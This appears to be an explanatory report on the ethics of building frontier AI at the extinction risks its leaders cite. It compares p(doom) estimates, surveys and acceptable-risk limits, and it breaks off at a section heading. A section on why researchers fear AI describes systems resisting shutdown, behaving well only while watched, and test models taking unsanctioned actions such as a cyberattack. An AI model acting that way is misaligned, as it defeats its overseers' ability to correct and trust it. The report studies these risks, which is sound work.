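# Is it defensible to keep building frontier AI at the extinction risks its own leaders cite?

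## Why the builders' own estimates raise a moral question

The chief executives of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have all warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Several company heads and senior researchers have also estimated the chance of catastrophe, usually at between 1 and 25 percent, though they do not all mean the same event by it. The companies are still building more powerful systems. Specialists were the first to debate whether this is morally defensible, and the dispute reached the general public in September 2026.

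### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

The warnings came before the companies' products. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes the line on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

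On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, turned such remarks into an official position of sorts by publishing its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures from people working in AI. The organisers noted in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders did not sign.

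That sentence contains no probability, date or promise to stop anything, though people often read more into it. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could have signed in good conscience, since even a small chance of everyone dying might deserve priority. The organisers also said the danger came from "advanced, future AI systems", which excludes the chatbots of 2023. But after signing, the heads of three rival companies could not claim to be unaware that AI might cause extinction.

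Over the next three years, the best-known warnings came from people leaving the companies. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, with Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a post that a senior colleague endorsed, and the colleague added his own extinction estimate. Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The size of the audience is not evidence that the warning is true because, as Lichtenberg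 notes, a belief can spread simply because people keep encountering it, whether it is true or false.

The new audience found it strange that people who say AI may kill everyone are building it. The warnings had not stopped them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated misbehaving models. She also reported that on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model it considered significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

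Insiders have offered explanations for building AI despite the risks. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, cited commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Elon Musk, who spent years warning about AI before founding an AI company, said he concluded that it was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant". These remarks may be enough to explain the behaviour, but they don't establish whether it is right.

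### What the companies are building, and why some researchers fear it

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas a chess program can only play chess. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not exist yet, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all named human-level or superhuman AI as their goal, according to *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026). Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with the same computer and internet access as a person working remotely.

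*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is difficult because developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a vast set of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, and then have to find out what they have made. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so good scores could not show which of the two the agent had learned.

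*Recursive self-improvement* is AI helping to build more capable AI, which speeds up the next round. Part of this loop is already running. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic uses the term only for the complete loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and said it had not reached that point.

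The argument for expecting loss of control is that developers are trying to build systems more capable than themselves, using a method that does not let them choose or inspect a system's goals with any precision. Some of these systems may pursue goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a capable system with the wrong goal could resist correction, or behave well only while testers are watching. Recursive self-improvement would increase the risk, because small faults could carry over into each successor and grow while people understood less and less of the process. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that without more robust alignment he expects "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

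Other experts reject this, some because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities and others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues report the disagreement without settling it. They list three conditions that would all have to hold for the scenario to happen: the system has abilities that could defeat human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the chance. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough. That judgement quickly became dated. By the summer Anthropic was citing a measurement of at least 16 hours for its Mythos Preview model, and Nolan reported that models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.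 Those incidents are evidence of tendency and opportunity, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could hold out against people determined to stop it.

Loss of control is only part of what people fear. Axios calls "doom" a catch-all, and it includes people deliberately using AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

### Expected value, and what it leaves out

Arguments about whether a gamble is worth taking usually rest on *expected value*: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a patient has 40 years left to live. An operation has a 90 percent chance of giving her 10 more years and a 10 percent chance of killing her on the table. Measured in years of life, its expected value is

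0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 9 − 4 = +5 years.

By this measure the operation is a good bet, and a patient who cares only about her average prospects will accept it. But the result would also be +5 if the surgeon operated without asking her. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* treats this as a general weakness of the method, which does not distinguish morally between taking a risk for one's own gain and imposing it on someone else. Most people think the two differ morally, and much of the argument about AI depends on where the line between them falls.

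### Three questions that public argument runs together

Axios, in its column *Behind the Curtain*, asked readers whether they would board a plane at the odds AI leaders give. It then asked, "Would you build a plane and let others on at those odds?" A person could be willing to board the plane but not to build it for others. The AI debate involves the same distinction between accepting a risk and imposing it on others, with a further question for AI companies' staff.

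**Should humanity take the risk?** Answering this means weighing the chance of extinction against what AI might bring, such as cures, wealth and longer lives, and against the option of going more slowly. Expected value is an appropriate way to compare these options, although people disagree about how to value the outcomes and whether to count people not yet born.

Even if building frontier AI were a good gamble for humanity, that would not show that a private company has the authority to take it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, observes that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, but that attempts to define it run into notorious puzzles. A strict version of the right would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger. A rule that permits any risk whose total benefits exceed its total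 harms would let a company endanger some people for the profit of others. A workable rule has to fall between these two and cover a risk that nobody on Earth can opt out of.

An engineer at a large company can defend her part in the work by arguing that it will go ahead with or without her. A safety researcher can add that her presence makes the outcome less bad. Coxon and Christiano share much of the fear about AI, but in the same week of September 2026 Coxon left Anthropic because of the danger and Christiano joined OpenAI's board to reduce it.

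Whether humanity should build superintelligence and whether a particular company may build it now can have different answers. Someone might want humanity to build it eventually, under public control and after a vote, but deny that any present company may do so now. Anthropic, by contrast, defends continuing its own work even though it thinks a slower pace would probably be good for the world. It expects that it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that stopping alone would accomplish much less. This position is consistent, whether or not its factual premises are true.

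In much of the public debate, people answer one of these questions when they were asked another. "AI will cure cancer" is a reason for humanity to accept some risk, but it has little bearing on who gets to decide. "If we stop, China will build it" might excuse a company, but anyone who argues this concedes that the race itself is a disaster. Someone who says "I work on safety" is defending only their own job.

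### Judging by the true risk and by the agent's own belief

Many readers will doubt the figures altogether. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport holds that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Yet he titled another essay on the same episode *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He can consistently hold both views, and the philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the terms to explain why.

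*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out several senses in which Parfit said an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming the agent's beliefs about those facts were true, and in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming the truth of what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe.

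*Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought* (McHugh and Way, 2017) uses a medical case that shows how far the senses can diverge. A doctor must choose between two drugs for a patient who will die without treatment. Everything she knows indicates that the first drug is the cure and the second is lethal, but in fact the first is lethal. If she prescribes it, she does the wrong thing in the fact-relative sense, but few people would call her a bad doctor. In the reverse case, another doctor believes that a drug kills one patient in ten, gives it to a stranger without asking, and later learns that it was harmless. He should still lose his licence, even though nobody died.

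AI executives who believe their own estimates could be in that second doctor's position. If it would be wrong to build frontier AI at a 10 percent extinction risk, then someone who believes the risk is that high and builds it anyway acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense, even if Newport is right that the danger was never there. A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss the moral question by rejecting the estimate. Some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends only on the facts, whatever she knows. But they commonly treat blame as a separate matter, and it can still depend on what she believed.

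This way of judging has limits that both sides of the debate tend to overlook. It has to account for everything the person believes. An executive may think there is a 10 percent chance of extinction if her company continues and a 15 percent chance if it leaves the field to rivals. By her estimates, continuing lowers the risk. Quoting the 10 percent against her without the 15 would be unfair, though she should still explain how she arrived at the 15.

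A harder objection is that the leaders may not believe their own estimates. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that some executives never took in what they were saying, because their words show no grief or horror. Others suspected that the September warnings were marketing, since they came weeks before Anthropic's planned share offering. If a speaker does not believe the figure, the belief-relative charge fails, but the speaker can instead be charged with telling the public that it may be about to die without meaning it.

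Ignorance is not an excuse either. If belief were the only test, an executive who had never looked into the risk and put it at zero would be judged less harshly than one who had studied it and said 10 percent. The evidence-relative sense avoids this result because its standard for both is what the evidence supports. It also avoids the mistake critics make when they treat an executive's admission as proof of the danger. An estimate is good evidence of what its author believes, but how much it reveals about the actual risk depends on how the author arrived at it.

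### The order of the assessment

The figures come first, because judging people by their beliefs requires knowing exactly what they believe, including whether they mean extinction or some wider catastrophe, by what date, and on what condition. Proposed limits on acceptable risk come next, since a hard limit would rule out some gambles regardless of their benefits. The popular comparison with Russian roulette is then used to test whether AI development resembles things we already condemn. The promised gains in wealth and longer lives follow, because they matter most to whether humanity should take the risk at all. After these come the main defences of a particular company's decision to continue, which are that rivals would build frontier AI anyway and that companies can stop in time. The report ends with what leaders, employees and governments must each answer for, which depends on all the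 earlier questions.

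## Establish what each quoted probability refers to

People in the AI industry call someone's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe their *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". People who give a p(doom) are often estimating different things. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board, gave five figures in the autumn of 2026, ranging from 4 percent to about 50 percent, and most of that spread does not reflect a change of mind.

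Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026) puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. In a November lecture in Toronto, he spoke of "a coin flip" and also of "maybe 20 percent", according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026). Days later, he told Patel in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

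### Five things to ask of an estimate

The 10 percent is the probability of an AI takeover, which Christiano defined in Toronto as AI systems pursuing goals and "calling the shots" on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, also quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover that left most people alive would still count. The 20 percent is the probability that within a year misaligned AI stops an ordinary person from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. This event is broader than a takeover, so both figures can be right for the same year.

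Christiano's 4 percent and 15 percent estimates differ only because they have different deadlines. Comparing estimates with different deadlines requires converting them to a yearly rate, which is impossible for an estimate with no deadline.

Many estimates also carry a condition, which tends to disappear when other people repeat them. Christiano's coin flip applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but Wilkins opens with a coin toss as possibly the best odds on offer. Something similar happened in 2023, when Christiano gave a "50/50 chance of doom" once AI reached human level. The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, left out the second half. If the catastrophe can happen only once someone builds such an AI, one multiplication gives the overall figure:

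P(catastrophe) = P(AI is built) × P(catastrophe if it is built)

Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then, should put the chance of both at 30 percent.

It also matters who gives a probability and what it is based on. Christiano wrote that his September figures express subjective belief and do not come from a model, which is a reason not to make much of the rise from 4 percent to 10. He did have new evidence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. But in saying "more like 10 than 1", he only picked the closer of two round numbers. His September figure of 4 percent arguably fits that description too, since 4 is four times 1 and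 10 is only two and a half times 4.

### What the leaders said

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance in 2023 of what Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, calls "a catastrophic outcome". Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100, so the 25 percent must cover every future that is not very good, including a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. That is broader than the definition of p(doom) in Axios' *Amodei on AI*, which is the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Extinction is at most part of Amodei's 25 percent, and he did not say how large a part. His January 2026 essay, as Axios summarised it, warned of "civilization-level damage", which is also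 broader than extinction.

Sources differ on Elon Musk's figure. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gives 10 to 20 percent, while Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives 10 to 30 percent. Neither says what Musk counted as doom or over what period. In July 2025 Musk said AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

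Geoffrey Hinton has given several estimates too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he personally put the existential threat at "more than 50 percent". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, attributes to him a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. These estimates are compatible if he adjusted the lower one to account for colleagues who think the risk is small. Hinton puts little weight on any of them. He told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are making "a wild guess", and told the BBC in 2026 that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knew how to produce a sensible estimate.

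Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered the clearest question in 2011, when an interviewer asked him about the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. For the year after something like human-level AI arrives, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Christiano's 2023 figures are nearly as well specified. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future in the same period. If mass death counts as messing up the future, the other 26 points cover outcomes in which most people survive but humanity's future is still irreversibly messed up.

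Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed his colleague Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10 percent within the next decade. His estimate refers to extinction by 2036, although Shendruk gave the date as 2030 when she repeated it. Hubinger considers current models low-risk but worries about superintelligence, for which he said Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment. In the same exchange, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote more vaguely of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years, and gave no number, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

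Other leaders refuse to give a probability. Sam Altman told a reporter in July 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low", but would not offer even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He added that anyone with an exact figure must be better at statistics than he was. Six weeks later he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stop development if he had to. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle "It's not zero" and said anything more would be guessing. Google CEO Sundar Pichai has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but describes himself as optimistic.

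Declining to give a percentage is a reasonable way to avoid false precision, but it can also be a way to avoid commitment. "Not zero" covers both a one-in-a-billion chance and a 50 percent chance, so it doesn't show whether Ibrahim thinks the risk is tolerable. Altman's "very low" is slightly more specific, but he would still have to say whether it includes 1 percent.

All these estimates rest on personal judgement. The other four answers, as far as the reported words supply them, are as follows.

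| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI arrives | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI arrives | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly harms its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI arrives | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
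| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | None | None | Axios |
| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% | "Existential threat" | None | None | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Hinton, as reported in 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction, in the reporter's words | Three decades | None | Royle |
| Musk, as reported in 2025 | Up to 20% | "p(doom)" | None | None | Axios |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | Axios |
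| Altman, July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None | None | TMZ |
| Ibrahim, August 2026 | "Not zero" | AI wipes out humanity | None | None | Royle |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | All humans die | 10 years | None | Axios |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | None | *personal statement on joining the openai board* |
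| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | None; higher if developers race | Patel |
| LeCun, as reported in 2026 | Far below the chance of nuclear holocaust | "p(doom)" | None | None | Axios |

### Quoting a figure for catastrophe as one for extinction

This is the most common error in the debate, and sceptics make it as well as alarmists. Royle repeats Amodei's 25 percent and explains "the future" as "our existence". Shendruk, who thinks the figures are worthless, defines p(doom) as the chance of human extinction and then lists Amodei's 10 to 25 percent under that definition.

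A person's probability of catastrophe sets an upper limit on their probability of extinction, because extinction is one kind of catastrophe. Someone who gives catastrophe 25 percent cannot consistently give extinction more than 25 percent for the same period and under the same conditions. The figure doesn't set a lower limit, so Amodei's words are compatible with an extinction risk of 20 percent or 1 percent.

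None of the statements above from the current heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gives a number for extinction alone. Critics who want an insider's extinction figure have to use Hubinger's, which comes from a senior researcher, or Legg's, which is 15 years old and spans a factor of ten. The companies would still need a very good justification for a 25 percent chance of permanent dictatorship or a billion deaths. But moral arguments that depend on extinction in particular, such as those about the loss of all future generations, need an extinction figure.

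### The low estimates

Low estimates are also repeated carelessly. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known sceptic. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes his estimate as effectively zero. But Axios quotes LeCun as saying that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This only ranks the two risks, so someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 5 percent chance this century could agree with him and still give AI half a percent.

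Some low estimates specify an outcome and a date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the predictions. They estimate the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Their estimate for extinction would have to be lower still. They also forecast much smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths, so people will be able to check part of their record.

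Many sceptics base their numbers on a specific view of the future, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "replacement doctrine": AI will take over many human tasks, perhaps most of them, but will not bring the radically new capabilities that could end civilisation. People who hold this view assign a low value to the first factor in the multiplication above. They may never have estimated what would happen if superintelligence did arrive. Someone who gives it a 2 percent chance of arriving can report a tiny p(doom) even if they think it would be lethal.

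Field's survey of 111 AI experts found a similar divide between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an agent that may escape control. 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field suggests that better explanation would help, but people may instead learn about these concepts because they are already worried. Only 10 percent of the people he contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship he was affiliated with.

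### What the surveys asked

Surveys at least reach people who don't volunteer their p(doom) in interviews. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, 15 percent of those contacted. All had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. They estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but different groups saw different wordings.

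| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Both figures cover not only extinction but also humanity surviving under the permanent control of machines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how the January 2024 headlines nonetheless reported a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

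Respondents asked about loss of control (the middle row) also gave a median twice as high as those asked about AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the form of the question.

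The survey is also three years old. Its respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. That estimate was far too long. The error counts more directly against their timelines than against their risk estimates, but the two are related because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* still leads with an even older finding, from 2022, that 48 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. In the larger 2023 survey, that share was 38 percent.

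A newer study gives higher probabilities, but for a much less severe event. In June 2026 the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech published the views of 272 AI experts, who had answered anonymously over three rounds. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that the experts thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk were each more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. With practical precautions, five types were. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a large enough financial crash could pass the threshold without killing anyone. So comparing this 10 percent with the 5 percent from 2023 doesn't show that experts have doubled their estimate of extinction.

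The choice of respondents can affect a quoted probability even more than the choice of outcome they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a close variant of the 2023 question. The median answer was already around 50 percent before the event began. Because these respondents had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, their answers can't be generalized to other groups.

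The best-known forecasting exercise on extinction alone is still a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Shendruk reports that 169 AI experts and forecasters estimated the probability of extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk gave the highest median of any group, 4.75 percent, and individual answers in most groups ranged from zero to about 75 percent.

### Whether such numbers can carry moral weight

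Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of its questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build AI better than humans at every task. The survey's results suggest that this assumption didn't inflate the answers. The three questions in the table do not contain it. A separate question about AI's long-run effects does, and its mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9 percent, lower than any mean in the table. However, that question also made respondents divide 100 percent among good and bad outcomes, which may have lowered that mean.

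Dietterich also doubts that most respondents performed any careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to defend their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, regretted it because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it is still useful to know whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously. That is a fair defence of the survey as a poll of opinion, but it doesn't make the median a measurement of risk.

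Marketing is a poor explanation for the evidence, though companies preparing to sell shares deserve some suspicion. Axios reports critics' view that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and Harford notes that people often make predictions to get attention. But in the post announcing that he had left his job, Coxon denied that it was a stunt and said that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Legg's estimate predates ChatGPT by 11 years. The 272 experts in the Queensland study answered anonymously, and many of them do not work in the industry.

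Commercial interest can also lead executives to understate the risk. A chief executive who wants investors, customers and light regulation has good reason to call it "very low". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks everyone who leads or co-founded a frontier AI company as having a conflict of interest, whether their number is high or low. If that conflict is a reason to discount Amodei's figure, it is also a reason to discount Altman's reassurance.

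The most serious objection is that none of these estimates comes from a validated method. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches "more credible than yours or ours". Weather forecasters, by contrast, have physics and long records. Tetlock usually deals with vague predictions by fixing a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting, but Harford observes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Averaging the estimates doesn't obviously help either if, as Shendruk argues, it only turns many baseless numbers into one.

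All of that is a reason to distrust 10 percent. It is equally a reason to distrust 0.1 percent, and uncertainty between the two does not leave a small risk. Suppose someone cannot decide whether the pessimists are right at 10 percent or the sceptics at 0.1 percent, and gives each view an even chance. Her overall probability is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%.

To get it below 1 percent, she would have to be about 91 percent confident that the sceptics are right. People who say nobody knows the odds rarely claim that much confidence.

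A weakness of this reply is that a doomsday cult could also use it to argue that everyone should give its prediction some weight. Shendruk points out that religions have been wrongly predicting the end of the world for thousands of years. The pessimists' view therefore needs support from evidence about AI itself: training methods that do not let developers choose a system's goals, models that have already taken unsanctioned actions, and the speed of recent progress. That evidence seems strong enough to rule out treating the risk as negligible, but it is much too weak to show whether the risk is 3 percent or 30 percent.

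A leader's own estimate is also hard to interpret because it includes a guess about what people will do. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a single p(doom) doesn't distinguish between someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe and someone who thinks it could but won't. Most people who give an estimate are predicting what others will do. But when the head of a frontier company says 25 percent, part of the figure is a prediction about that company's behavior, which the speaker has some power to change. A useful follow-up is to ask for two probabilities, one if the company carries on as planned and one if it stops.

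## Compare the figures with proposed limits on acceptable risk

The odds cited publicly in September 2026 were "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", according to Axios. Those odds sound too high, but judging them precisely requires an *acceptable-risk limit*, a probability above which an activity is impermissible whatever the developer wishes. Physicists, computer scientists and safety regulators have suggested limits or ways to calculate them. The results differ by a factor of more than a trillion, but a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade exceeds them all.

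### Put the figures in the same units

Regulators usually state their limits per year. AI leaders tend to give a figure for a decade or longer, or with no deadline. To convert a probability P over n years into a yearly risk r, assume the risk is the same every year and find the r that leaves the right chance of surviving the whole period:

(1 − r)^n = 1 − P, so r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 25 percent risk over ten years works out to 1 − 0.75^(1/10), or about 2.8 percent a year, and a 10 percent risk to about 1 percent a year. Dividing by ten gives similar results for these two, 2.5 and 1 percent, but it fails for large risks. A 90 percent risk over ten years is about 21 percent a year, while division gives 9 percent.

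The figure of 10 percent over ten years is the low end of Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate. None of the leaders quoted earlier gave a 25 percent risk of extinction over ten years, so that figure is only an example of a very high estimate.

Some estimates compare differently once they are converted to annual rates. Geoffrey Hinton's reported 10 to 20 percent over three decades comes to between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year, which is lower than Hubinger's figure even though the headline numbers overlap. Paul Christiano's 4 percent for the first year and 15 percent for three years imply about 6 percent in each of the second and third years. He therefore expects the risk to grow, so assuming a constant risk is a simplification. If superintelligence is the main danger, most of the risk falls around the time somebody builds it, and a yearly average favours the companies by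 understating the worst year.

It also helps to convert a probability into expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent extinction risk means

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 million expected deaths.

The expected number of deaths lets us compare a small chance of a huge disaster with a larger chance of a small one. It doesn't forecast the actual toll, because in this gamble either everyone dies or nobody does. The calculation can only use an estimate of the risk of extinction, not of wider catastrophe.

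Because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, a risk of extinction is also a risk of death for each person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk from AI is also about 1 in 100 a year. If he is right, AI roughly doubles the average person's yearly chance of dying.

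### Small risks accumulate

A risk limit that looks strict for one product can allow a very high total risk across an industry. The mathematician Häggström (2025) makes this point about a 2 percent limit in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. If OpenAI may take a 2 percent risk of destroying the world with GPT-5, then by the same reasoning it may take another with GPT-6, and its rivals may do so with each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Humanity's chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98^n, which first falls below half after 35 releases, at 49.3 percent. Frontier companies could easily make that many releases between them in a few years.

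The sum assumes that each release carries a separate, independent risk, which may be wrong. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the whole method of building these models is deadly, in which case the first release kills everyone, and a 98 percent chance that it is harmless. Then the total risk stays at 2 percent however many models the companies release. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. Surviving one model is some evidence that the next will be safe, but weak evidence if the next is much more capable. So the figure of 35 is an illustration, not a prediction, but risk does accumulate across releases, and the remedy is to set one limit for the whole programme. A total of 2 percent spread over 35 releases leaves about 0.06 percent for each, or 1 in 1,700. Somebody would have to divide that allowance among competing companies, which no company can do alone.

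Experts also make mistakes about how risk accumulates over time. Around 2000, physicists assessed a far-fetched worry that collisions at the RHIC particle collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One team calculated that the chance over the planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and announced that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent (2002) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this does not follow. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a risk as high as the team's upper bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 percent.

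### Limits proposed for the end of the world

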